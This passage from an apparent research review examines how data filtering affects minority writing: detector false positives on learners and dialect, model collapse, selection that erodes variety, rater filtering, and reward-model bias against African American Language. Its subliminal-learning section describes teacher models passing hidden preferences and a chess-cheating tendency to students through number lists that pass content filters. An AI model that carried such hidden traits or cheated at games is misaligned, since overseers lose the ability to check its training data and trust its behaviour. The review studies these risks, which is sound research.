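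Much of that spread comes from the method. The team converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, a threshold that suits some detectors and makes others useless. The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stayed the same. After editing, the false positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell about 9 points from 16.7%, while that of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is, rose about 6 points from 25.2%.

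Some detectors are therefore less likely to flag a writer with better English, while others are more likely to. This goes against the simple account that detectors flag clumsy English. The study has no group of native writers, so it can't show whether non-native academics fare worse than native ones.

The measured gap is small for autistic writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. With every post cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but the relative retention is above 0.99. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some of the newer posts may have been machine-written. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text,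 so the result is weak evidence about current detectors.

Park and colleagues tested what appears to be the same OpenAI detector, and it flagged 93% of their human-written manuscripts, compared with under 2% of posts in the Reddit study. The gap may partly reflect how each team set up the detector. If the gap is mostly real, the difference between a forum post and a formal manuscript affects this detector's results far more than the difference between the two groups of Reddit users.

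Kirichenko's study of Russian text supports the idea that the conditions of writing affect the score. Four language models each completed 45 writing tasks twice, once from a neutral brief and once from a brief that told them to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored the results with four methods. The second set scored as less machine-like on three of them and more machine-like on the fourth, which used another language model as the judge. In a separate test, removing only the bold and italic markup from a document changed the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human".

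Kirichenko trained a classifier that was given only the name of the platform each text came from, and in the typical test it separated machine texts from human ones perfectly. It could do this because the human texts came from some platforms and the machine texts from others, as in most such collections. A detector trained on such data can learn to recognise where texts came from and still score well in tests, but its results may mean very little on a platform it has not met before. The same study cites a Russian benchmark on which a detector recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine translations with only 62%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a problem for small languages because machine translations also pass the language filters.

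These studies give good evidence that some detectors treat learners' essays unfairly, and weaker evidence of the same for writing in dialect. They do not show how many web pages by learners or dialect writers a developer would lose. Measuring that would require testing current detectors, including the best commercial ones, on web pages of ordinary length whose authors are known. Most of this research leaves out the best commercial detectors.

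### Trusting only well-connected sites

Instead of using detectors, a developer could keep only pages from well-connected sites, where synthetic text is rarer. Visokay and colleagues sort domains into six tiers by PageRank. The top tier consists mostly of platforms and large institutions, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida, as well as many personal sites. The Shetland village website would almost certainly be there too.

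The paper's figures imply that about 26% of the pages in those two tiers are synthetic. Of every 10,000 pages in the whole crawl, 2,360 are synthetic and 7,640 are human, and three possible rules would have these effects:

| Rule | Pages kept | Synthetic share of pages kept | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 24% | 0 |
| Drop the lowest tier (about 40% of pages) | 6,000 | 21% | 2,900 (38%) |
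| Drop the two lowest tiers | 2,950 | 18% | 5,200 (68%) |
| Keep only the top tier | 270 | 12% | 7,400 (97%) |

Dropping the two lowest tiers would remove nearly three human pages for every synthetic one, and almost a fifth of the remaining pages would still be synthetic. Even a poor detector would do far better. If it caught 90% of synthetic pages and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, it would remove 764 human pages instead of about 5,200, and only 3% of the remaining pages would be synthetic.

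The rule does so badly because the tiers are too similar. Synthetic text is more than twice as common at the bottom of the ranking as at the top, but most text in every tier is human-written. A list of trusted sites would also add to the crawler's bias toward well-connected domains.

### Judging a whole collection

Developers can also estimate how much of a collection is synthetic without classifying individual pages. One method, which Visokay and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, uses shifts in word frequency. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human documents and 5% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of the documents in a new collection, a quarter of that collection is probably synthetic, since (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. In practice, researchers combine the frequencies of many words. A developer could then exclude a heavily synthetic source or give it less weight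 in the training mixture.

So far researchers have mainly used this method on scientific papers and peer reviews, which are uniform enough to provide a stable baseline for how people wrote before chatbots. The web has no such baseline, and a change of subject can shift word frequencies as much as a change of author. The markers also become less reliable over time. Kirichenko cites evidence that words publicly named as typical of chatbots soon became rarer in scientific abstracts.

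A compromise is to judge each website as a whole. At its error rates for English, Open Pangram would flag four or five pages on a site with 100 human pages, and about 72 on a site with 100 synthetic pages. A rule that rejected sites with more than 30 flagged pages would hardly ever make a mistake if the errors were independent, but they cluster within sites. If a site's template triggers false alarms, the detector may flag most of its pages, and the rule would then remove the whole site, including pages that a page-by-page filter would have kept.

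Small sites also provide fewer pages to test with such a rule. In the two lowest tiers, the median domain had between 9 and 28 pages, depending on the sample. Many small sites probably mix human and machine-written pages. If the volunteer in Shetland let a chatbot write the ferry times, the history page and the welcome message, a rule for whole sites could remove the fisherman's account of the storm too.

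## What synthetic text does to rare kinds of writing, and when selection makes it worse

Filtering with an AI-text detector removes some human writing by mistake, and whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the synthetic pages would do if they stayed in the training data. The harm is likely to be greatest for writing that is already scarce. A model trained on only a few examples of a dialect may never produce that dialect, and the next model may then be trained on the first model's output.

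### How a dialect can disappear by chance

Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a large source are in Shetland dialect, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents drawn from it at random. On average, one of them will be in the dialect, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none will be. In that case the model won't learn the dialect, and a second model trained only on the first model's output can't learn it either.

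If a dialect document gets into the sample, the dialect faces the same risk in the next round. If each model reproduces the proportions it saw, the dialect has about a 53% chance of having vanished after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. The process is not biased against the dialect. Its average share over many repetitions stays at 0.1%, because in the few cases where it survives, it has usually grown.

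Larger samples make the dialect much less likely to disappear by chance. With 10,000 documents per round, about ten would be in the dialect, and the chance of losing it within ten rounds falls to about 18%. With a million documents, about 1,000 would be in the dialect, and it would typically take thousands of rounds to disappear. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate a dialect with thousands of pages in a web-sized corpus. The greater danger is anything that lowers its share in every round, such as a model that favours common wording or a filter that favours other kinds of text.

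### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the dialect example, each round's text replaces the previous round's, but on the real web, new pages mostly join the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch.

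The models' error in predicting held-out stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to the old ones. More text does not explain the whole difference, because the error also rose, though more slowly, when the team used a growing collection of purely synthetic stories. The experiment's main weakness is that the original stories contained little rare writing to lose, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them in language for kindergarten children.

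A simple model explains the result. Each round fits a linear equation to data that the previous equation generated. When new data replace the old, every round adds an error of the same size, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulate, the data from round *i* are mixed with all the earlier data, and the error they add shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthens such results by proving that they hold with probability 1, not only on average.

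Accumulation also protects any dialect document in the first sample, since nobody deletes it, but its share of the data can still fall. If none of the later models writes in the dialect, one document in 1,000 becomes one in 11,000 after ten rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image models on photographs of faces. Even with accumulation, later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories, though they still varied major features such as gender.

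### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is a serious threat partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they sort into three families:

| What gets worse | Definitions of collapse | Relevance to minority writing |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on real data | A catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit | Low, because rare writing barely affects the average |
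| The range of what models produce | Variety shrinks towards zero; whole kinds of data vanish or blur together; rare examples vanish; models produce things unlike any real data | High |
| The value of extra data | Adding data improves the model less than the usual trend predicts | Indirect, because groups with little data find it harder to catch up |

If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test text, doubling a model's error on the dialect raises its average error by only 0.1%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error stayed level, but rare writing could still have been seriously damaged. Researchers who define collapse differently can also reach opposite conclusions from the same chart. In an earlier study of image models, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought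 collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average performance will not collapse, since developers keep old data and improve their filtering. They also expect some rare data, and some whole kinds of data, to be lost, though they cannot say how much or how fast. They made this forecast by judgement, weighing the studies by how realistic they are, and no experiment has measured the loss directly.

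He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained models on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained each later model only on reports written by the one before. By the fourth synthetic generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Common findings such as pneumonia still appeared in the sampled reports, but masses, nodules and fractures no longer did.

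Simple measures of variety can miss this damage. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model and notes on glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. All of these runs replaced all the human text, which is the worst case. The team found that mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved variety.

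### Gender bias that grows before other damage

Training on synthetic text can also strengthen stereotypes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it further on those, and repeated this cycle five times. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote only about half of the text. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

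To measure bias, the team asked the model to pick a person's profession from two options, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The gap score is the square root of the average of the squared differences, so large gaps count heavily. The table gives the gap score, followed by the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the test of academic subjects:

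| Further rounds of training | Human text only | Synthetic text, seeded | Synthetic text, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.3 | 15.84 / 42.0 | 16.36 / 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.2 | 15.37 / 39.5 | 18.82 / 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.44 / 36.3 | 15.90 / 35.5 | 15.64 / 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.6 | 20.37 / 33.8 | 13.93 / 26.9 |
| 5 | not run | 19.38 / 32.1 | 13.45 / 24.6 |

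After one seeded round, the gap had grown by a fifth while the MMLU score had barely changed. Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse", early damage that the usual measures do not detect. The later rounds fit that description less well, because the seeded model lost ten points on MMLU and the few-shot model ended up no better than guessing, with a gap close to where it started.

In the human-text column, the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU after four more rounds of training on the same human biographies, compared with 8.3 for the seeded synthetic text. Most of the seeded model's loss on MMLU therefore comes from repeated training on a small set of biographies, whoever wrote them. The gap did not grow with human text, which is good evidence that the synthetic text caused it to grow.

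The study also reports that the model's perplexity improved, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version. The team measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the drop shows that the biographies became easier to predict, not that the model got better at predicting human writing.

In the first seeded round, attorneys and physicians account for 83% of the net increase in the squared gaps. The model had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the gap between its accuracy on male attorneys and its lower accuracy on female attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 39.9. The results have no margins of error, so a change of two or three points in one round could be partly noise.

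A second set of runs makes the overall finding more convincing. In each round, the team restarted from an earlier version of the model instead of continuing to train the same one. MMLU scores fell by at most five points, and the gap still ranged from 14.2 to 19.7. Across both sets, all 20 rounds with synthetic text produced a larger gap than any round with human text alone. However, the runs covered only one small model and one kind of text, and they tested how the model treats men and women in standard English, so they don't show what happens to a dialect.

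### Are small languages most at risk?

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, if chance were the only cause, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. The calculation assumes about a quadrillion tokens of public text. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that many languages have far less, and argue that collapse will affect speakers of those languages first.

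They suggest that synthetic text will dominate sooner in communities with few resources for their population, because the amount of human text online depends on a community's resources, while the amount of chatbot text will depend more on its population. In an invented example, language A has 10 million speakers and a million human-written pages, and language B has a million speakers and 10,000 human-written pages. If chatbots produce one page for every 100 speakers, synthetic text makes up 9% of the pages in A and 50% of those in B.

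Jarvis and colleagues also argue that these communities can't easily pay for more human text. They cite an estimate that paying people to write a model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model on it. In one theoretical model they use, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if the data is clean, but 100 times as much if 10% of it is synthetic. A community with little human text may then have to add synthetic text just to keep its language visible in multilingual corpora.

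The evidence for all this is limited. Jarvis and colleagues report one preliminary experiment, which measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages. It predicted Indonesian and Albanian sentences less well than English and French ones. When the team added sentences that GPT-2 had generated, the results changed most for Swedish and Polish. But a model predicts its own sentences easily, and the team does not report training a new model on the mixture. The experiment therefore shows which languages were unfamiliar to GPT-2, but not that a language is lost over generations of models.

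The estimates from Visokay and colleagues so far suggest the opposite, with synthetic text less common on pages without English than on English-only pages. But the non-English estimate combines large languages with tiny ones. In many small languages, most FineWeb2 documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, so one site could make a great difference. If editors of a small Wikipedia machine-translated the English articles they copy, the output could become a large part of that language's training text. This is plausible, but these findings do not show how much machine translation small Wikipedias contain or how it affects a model.

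Jarvis and colleagues raise some objections themselves. People usually tell a model which language to write in, so a language need not disappear from its output just because it is rare in the training data. In experiments where people learn an artificial language from one another, repeated learning can also make the language more regular and easier to learn, although it can lose useful distinctions. They also acknowledge that most experiments on collapse use theoretical models, controlled datasets or well-resourced settings. Nobody has yet shown that small languages are collapsing faster, though it is reasonable to expect them to have less margin for error.

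### A proof that selection can destroy variety

People often respond to synthetic text by keeping only the good part. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that this can backfire if "good" is defined too narrowly. They consider organisations such as hospitals, which can't share their records and so check synthetic data against their own small, unrepresentative collections.

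In their mathematical model, each document is a point in space, and similar documents lie close together. The points follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. In each round, the developer fits *μ* and Σ to all the data collected so far and generates new points from the fitted distribution. The developer then adds only the share *α* of new points that lie closest to a target **u*** to the collection. The original data always stay in the collection.

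Without the selection step, an earlier theorem shows that most of the variety survives. If each round adds *n* points, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) times its original value, or 98% when *n* is 100. Theorem 1 shows that selection removes this protection. As the number of rounds *t* grows, with probability 1:

*μ*ₜ → **u*** and Σₜ → 0

The average document moves to the target, and the variety around it shrinks to nothing. The original documents stay in the collection, but after *t* rounds they make up only 1/(*t* + 1) of it.

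Theorem 2 gives a rate for the loss. The total variance, written Tr(Σₜ), falls at least as fast as a constant times *t*^(−*ψ*), where *ψ* is a positive number that depends on how much selection narrows each batch. The simplest case has one dimension and a target in the middle of the data. There, *ψ* is 1 minus the variance of the kept points divided by the variance of all the new points. Each batch makes up 1/(*t* + 1) of the collection, so round *t* multiplies the overall variance by about 1 − *ψ*/(*t* + 1). Multiplying these factors together gives:

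| Share of new points kept | *ψ* | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.38 | 45% | 20% |

A lenient filter slows the loss considerably but does not stop it. Larger batches do not help either. In simulations by Qiao and colleagues, variety fell in nearly the same way whether each round added 100 points or 500. Larger samples can, however, prevent a dialect from being lost by chance.

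The proof relies on strong assumptions. The data follow a normal distribution and start near a fixed target, where the filter's score has its only peak. Most importantly, all new data come from the model and pass through the filter, so no new human data are added.

The team relaxed the first assumption by simulating 200 rounds with four less regular distributions. When old data was kept, between 95% and 104% of the original spread remained without selection, but less than 15% remained with it. One of these distributions contained a minority group, whose share shrank to about 16% with selection and ended between 21% and 28% without it. When selected data replaced the old data, the group disappeared or nearly did.

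### Tests on images and news summaries

Qiao and colleagues then tested the idea on image generators. They divided real pictures unevenly among ten parties, so that each had a narrow collection. In each round, the generator made four times as many images as needed, a selection method picked a quarter of them, and the next model trained on a sample of everything selected so far. The table shows recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, after ten rounds:

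| How images were selected | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average local image | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of local images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| By a shared average reference | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| By scores from every party | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These results only partly support the theory. On a combined measure of quality and variety, both local methods did worse than random selection on the two collections of objects and animals. But by recall alone, they reduced variety only on CIFAR-10, and on faces they did much better than random selection. The team suggests that faces have so much in common that even a narrow collection is a useful guide. The team also left the original training pictures out of the growing collection, so the experiment doesn't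 test the theorem's most surprising claim, that variety shrinks even when the old data stay.

In a smaller test on text, the team repeatedly trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, to summarise English news articles, and kept the summaries whose wording best matched reference summaries about technology. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected summaries, and the drop came early and persisted. This experiment is the closest of the set to web filtering, but it covers one model and one task, and the team does not present it as a broad test of language models.

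### Sharing a reference without sharing the data

The remedy in the last two rows of the table is to judge synthetic data against several collections at once. The parties holding these collections keep their real data private. Each calculates a set of points partway between its own data and a set supplied by the others, and they exchange only these points. After several exchanges, they have a stand-in for the real data that they can use to score the synthetic data.

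One version combines everything into a single average reference. This takes less computation and can be reused when new synthetic data arrive, but it blurs the differences between parties. The other version has every party score each item, and each further point from the same party adds less to the overall score. A party with a total of *z* points contributes log(1 + *z*). An item worth 1 point to a party that already has 9 adds about 0.10, while the same item adds 0.69 for a party that has none. The selection therefore tends to include items that suit each party, and this version did better when the parties' collections were very different.

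For web text, the equivalent would be a filter that uses reference texts from many communities and gives each community a say in what is selected. The method can't help a community that isn't included. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a biased majority of the parties could impose its preferences on everyone else.

### How far this applies to the web

Like the filter in the theorem, a web quality filter compares pages with a fairly narrow set of approved texts, and developers may use the same one for years. It is harsher in one respect, because it removes old human pages as well as new synthetic ones. In other ways, the comparison is weak. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* showed that classifier scores don't simply measure closeness to a target. Developers also change their filters and combine texts from several sources, and people keep writing new pages.

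New human text makes the most difference, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a rare dialect has a relative retention of *r* in every round, and a fraction *p* of the unfiltered text is synthetic. The human text always contains the same share of dialect, and each model reproduces the share it was trained on. After many rounds, the dialect's share of the training data settles at *r*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*) times its share of human writing:

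| Synthetic share of the unfiltered text | Dialect's share if *r* = 0.78 | Dialect's share if *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 50% |
| 24% (roughly the current estimate for the web) | 73% | 43% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 9% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The percentages compare the dialect's share of the training data with its share of human writing. At today's level of synthetic text, the filter's direct effect is much larger than the effect of feedback between models. The feedback becomes severe only if synthetic text makes up most of what developers collect. Total collapse can happen only if no new human text arrives, as in the theorem. The calculation is optimistic in one way, because a model that overproduces common wording would use the dialect less often than its training data did.

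Having many different chatbots on the web probably won't help much. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, trained small GPT-2 models on text from one model or several. Using several sources improved perplexity by about 2 points when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half of it was human. The share of synthetic text mattered far more than the number of models that wrote it. Wang did not measure the effect on minority writing.

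### When checking synthetic text works

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) presents selection as the solution to collapse. It argues that developers can keep improving models with synthetic data if they verify the data first, and examines the conditions under which this works. Qiao and colleagues accept that a good enough verifier can stabilise training. Their news experiment follows the set-up of *Beyond Model Collapse*, except that their reference summaries cover only technology. The two findings are compatible, since selection can prevent collapse if the reference covers everything the model should be able to do, but can speed it up if the reference covers only part of that.

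Another approach relies on AI-text detectors. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) argues that detection can solve the problem. A developer might give each document less weight the more likely it is to be synthetic, which is gentler than deleting every page the detector flags. But the result still depends on whose writing the detector misclassifies as synthetic. Suppose a detector gives human-written dialect a 60% chance of being synthetic and other human writing a 20% chance. If the weight is 1 minus that chance, the dialect gets a weight of 0.4 and the other writing 0.8. This would halve the dialect's share relative to other human writing, as would a filter with a relative retention of 0.50.

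Synthetic text is easiest to verify when a correct answer exists. A developer can run synthetic code to see whether it works, whatever its style. No such test exists for a story in Shetland dialect, so to check one, a developer would need readers who know the dialect or a reference collection that already contains plenty of it.

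## Filtering fine-tuning data by who or what wrote it

Fine-tuning data, whose makers are easier to identify than the authors of web pages, comes in several forms:

| Data | What one item contains | What a developer might ask about its source |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A request and an answer to imitate | Did a person or a chatbot write the answer, and under whose instructions? |
| Ranked pairs | A request, two answers and a mark for the better one | Who ranked them, and what did "better" mean? |
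| Reward scores | A request, an answer and a number from a reward model | Whose rankings trained the reward model? |

A reward model, trained on ranked pairs, predicts which answers people prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots and to select data.

According to Ziems and colleagues, annotators wrote all of Databricks' Dolly-15k dataset, while Stanford trained its Alpaca model on instructions produced by GPT-3.5. Rankings often come from a narrow group. A team at Peking University hired 28 annotators for its safety dataset. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had over 13,000 contributors, but 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. Some developers have a language model do the ranking from written principles, which gives more power to whoever writes the principles. Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. *From Noise to Signal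 to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

### How a majority rule erases three raters out of ten

Suppose ten raters each compare 100 pairs of answers to questions in Shetland dialect. In 60 pairs, one answer is plainly wrong and everyone picks the other. In the remaining 40, both answers are right, but one is in dialect and the other in standard English. Three raters always choose the dialect answer and seven always choose the standard one. The usual filters would treat those 40 pairs as follows:

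| Rule | What remains of the 40 pairs | Share favouring dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | 400 votes | 30% |
| Keep only the majority's choice | 40 labels | 0% |
| Drop pairs on which fewer than 80% of raters agree | Nothing | None left |
| Remove raters who match the majority on fewer than 80% of all pairs | 280 votes from seven raters | 0% |

The last rule is the most misleading. The three raters never contradict themselves, but they match the majority on only 60 of the 100 pairs, so the rule removes them. The remaining raters agree on every pair, which makes the data look excellent.

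Paying for more raters makes the loss worse. If 30% of a large pool prefers dialect, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will favour it about 22% of the time. With five raters this falls to 16%, and with 25 to about 2%.

Keeping every vote preserves the minority's view in the data, but not necessarily in the chatbot. For many datasets, researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), where *a* and *b* are the answers' reward scores. If 70% of votes go to the answer in standard English, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(7/3), or 0.85. The gap is modest because the vote was divided, but a chatbot trained only to get the highest score would still choose standard English every time.

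Developers also screen raters by comparing their responses with "gold" answers that the developers wrote. If those answers favored standard English, the same three people would fail. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices involved, including whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses, and finds that technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

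### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted their own ratings. One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 16.7% of pairs of requests with the same meaning received ratings more than 30 points apart out of 100.

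Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so this filter makes the labels stricter. But demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Filtering raters by whether they agree with themselves should therefore be much fairer to minorities than filtering by agreement with other raters, and it would keep all three dialect raters. The evidence on harm comes from only 100 raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that the filter produces better reward models.

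### Whose preferences count

The choice of raters also affects which people a model suits. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

The team then simulated panels of raters drawn from samples meant to represent the US or the UK. Each panel chose the model it rated highest, and the team measured how well that choice suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose badly. In the US, all-male panels served the population less well than mixed ones. All-white US panels appeared to do better than representative panels on the whole population's average rating, so a developer who checked only that average would have picked an all-white panel, even though these panels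 left non-white people worse off.

No model pleased most people. US participants chose the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside answers from three other models. The simulation selected among finished models rather than training new ones, and all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the mix of raters and the handling of disagreement changed how trained models behaved.

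These biases don't always favour the well-off. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of American social groups. People with incomes under $30,000 were among the better matches, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worse ones.

### Reward models and African American Language

If a developer keeps only the answers that a reward model scores highly, and the model gives lower scores to a dialect, the filter will remove more of that dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used software to rewrite the requests and answers in African American Language (AAL), following rules that AAL speakers had checked. Accuracy at scoring the preferred answer higher fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage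 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

All 17 models also scored the rewritten AAL answers lower than the mainstream originals, even when the request was in AAL. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. Part of the penalty may therefore be for awkward rewriting. AAL-speaking students had rated one set of rewriting rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human texts are also an imperfect check, because they were mostly tweets and none were replies to a request. AAL speakers also don't always want replies in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less desirable than a standard one.

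A follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a less regular bias. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to questions asked in standard English and in AAL. Eight scored the two versions differently, but on average they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and AAL for logic and planning. The differences were small. Only the questions changed dialect, so the experiment does not contradict the finding about answers written in AAL.

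Even a slight preference can build up if a developer repeats the selection. Suppose a chatbot answers in dialect 10% of the time. For each request, the developer generates two answers and trains the next version on the one with the higher score. If a standard answer beats an equally good dialect answer 60% of the time, the dialect's share of answers falls to 8.2% after one round and 5.4% after three.

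Replacing human raters with a language model does not eliminate dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rating tweets gave those in African American Language (AAL) lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. As the title indicates, the bias grows in side-by-side comparisons, which raters use to produce ranked pairs.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

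Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the best argument for checking who or what wrote the data as well as what it contains. A "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model through text that appears unrelated to the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal or public figure, then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter threw out anything that was not a properly formatted list. They trained a student, which was a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the lists that passed. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite and compared it with a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher.

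In the most striking case, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, about 78% of the student's answers about politicians named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% of the ordinary student's. The effect is uneven. Training on "their" numbers made some animals less popular, and a model from the French company Mistral hardly changed.

The content filter failed because no single list contained anything objectionable. A classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The signal can be spread thinly over thousands of lists. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number occurred. These random lists still passed on 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

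A teacher model can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a student trained on number lists from a teacher steered to cheat at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

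Content checks can still help sometimes. When a teacher model writes ordinary prose, subtle traces of its preference can remain, and follow-up studies cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models could often spot them.

### Does the student have to share the teacher's base model?

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same internal numbers. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's numbers in some direction, and training the student to imitate the teacher on any text tends to move the student's numbers in a similar direction. This explanation does not apply to a student that starts from different numbers. In the original study, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer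 between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition on many more pairs of models. They counted a run as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
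| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually weak.

Researchers have also disputed whether subliminal learning would matter in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues disagree. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model whose weights were all trained named the cat only 3% of the time, against 87% for one trained with the smallest add-on. But full training also passed on a preference when Feng and colleagues supplied far more lists, so using a large dataset doesn't prevent the effect.

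### When people wrote the text but a model chose it

Feng and colleagues also studied a method that passes on a bias without having the biased model write anything. It starts with an existing set of ranked pairs and measures how much an instruction such as "You love owls" changes a model's view of each pair. If the instruction is *s*, the request is *p*, and the preferred and rejected answers are A and B, the score is:

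*w* = [ln P(A | *p*, *s*) − ln P(B | *p*, *s*)] − [ln P(A | *p*) − ln P(B | *p*)]

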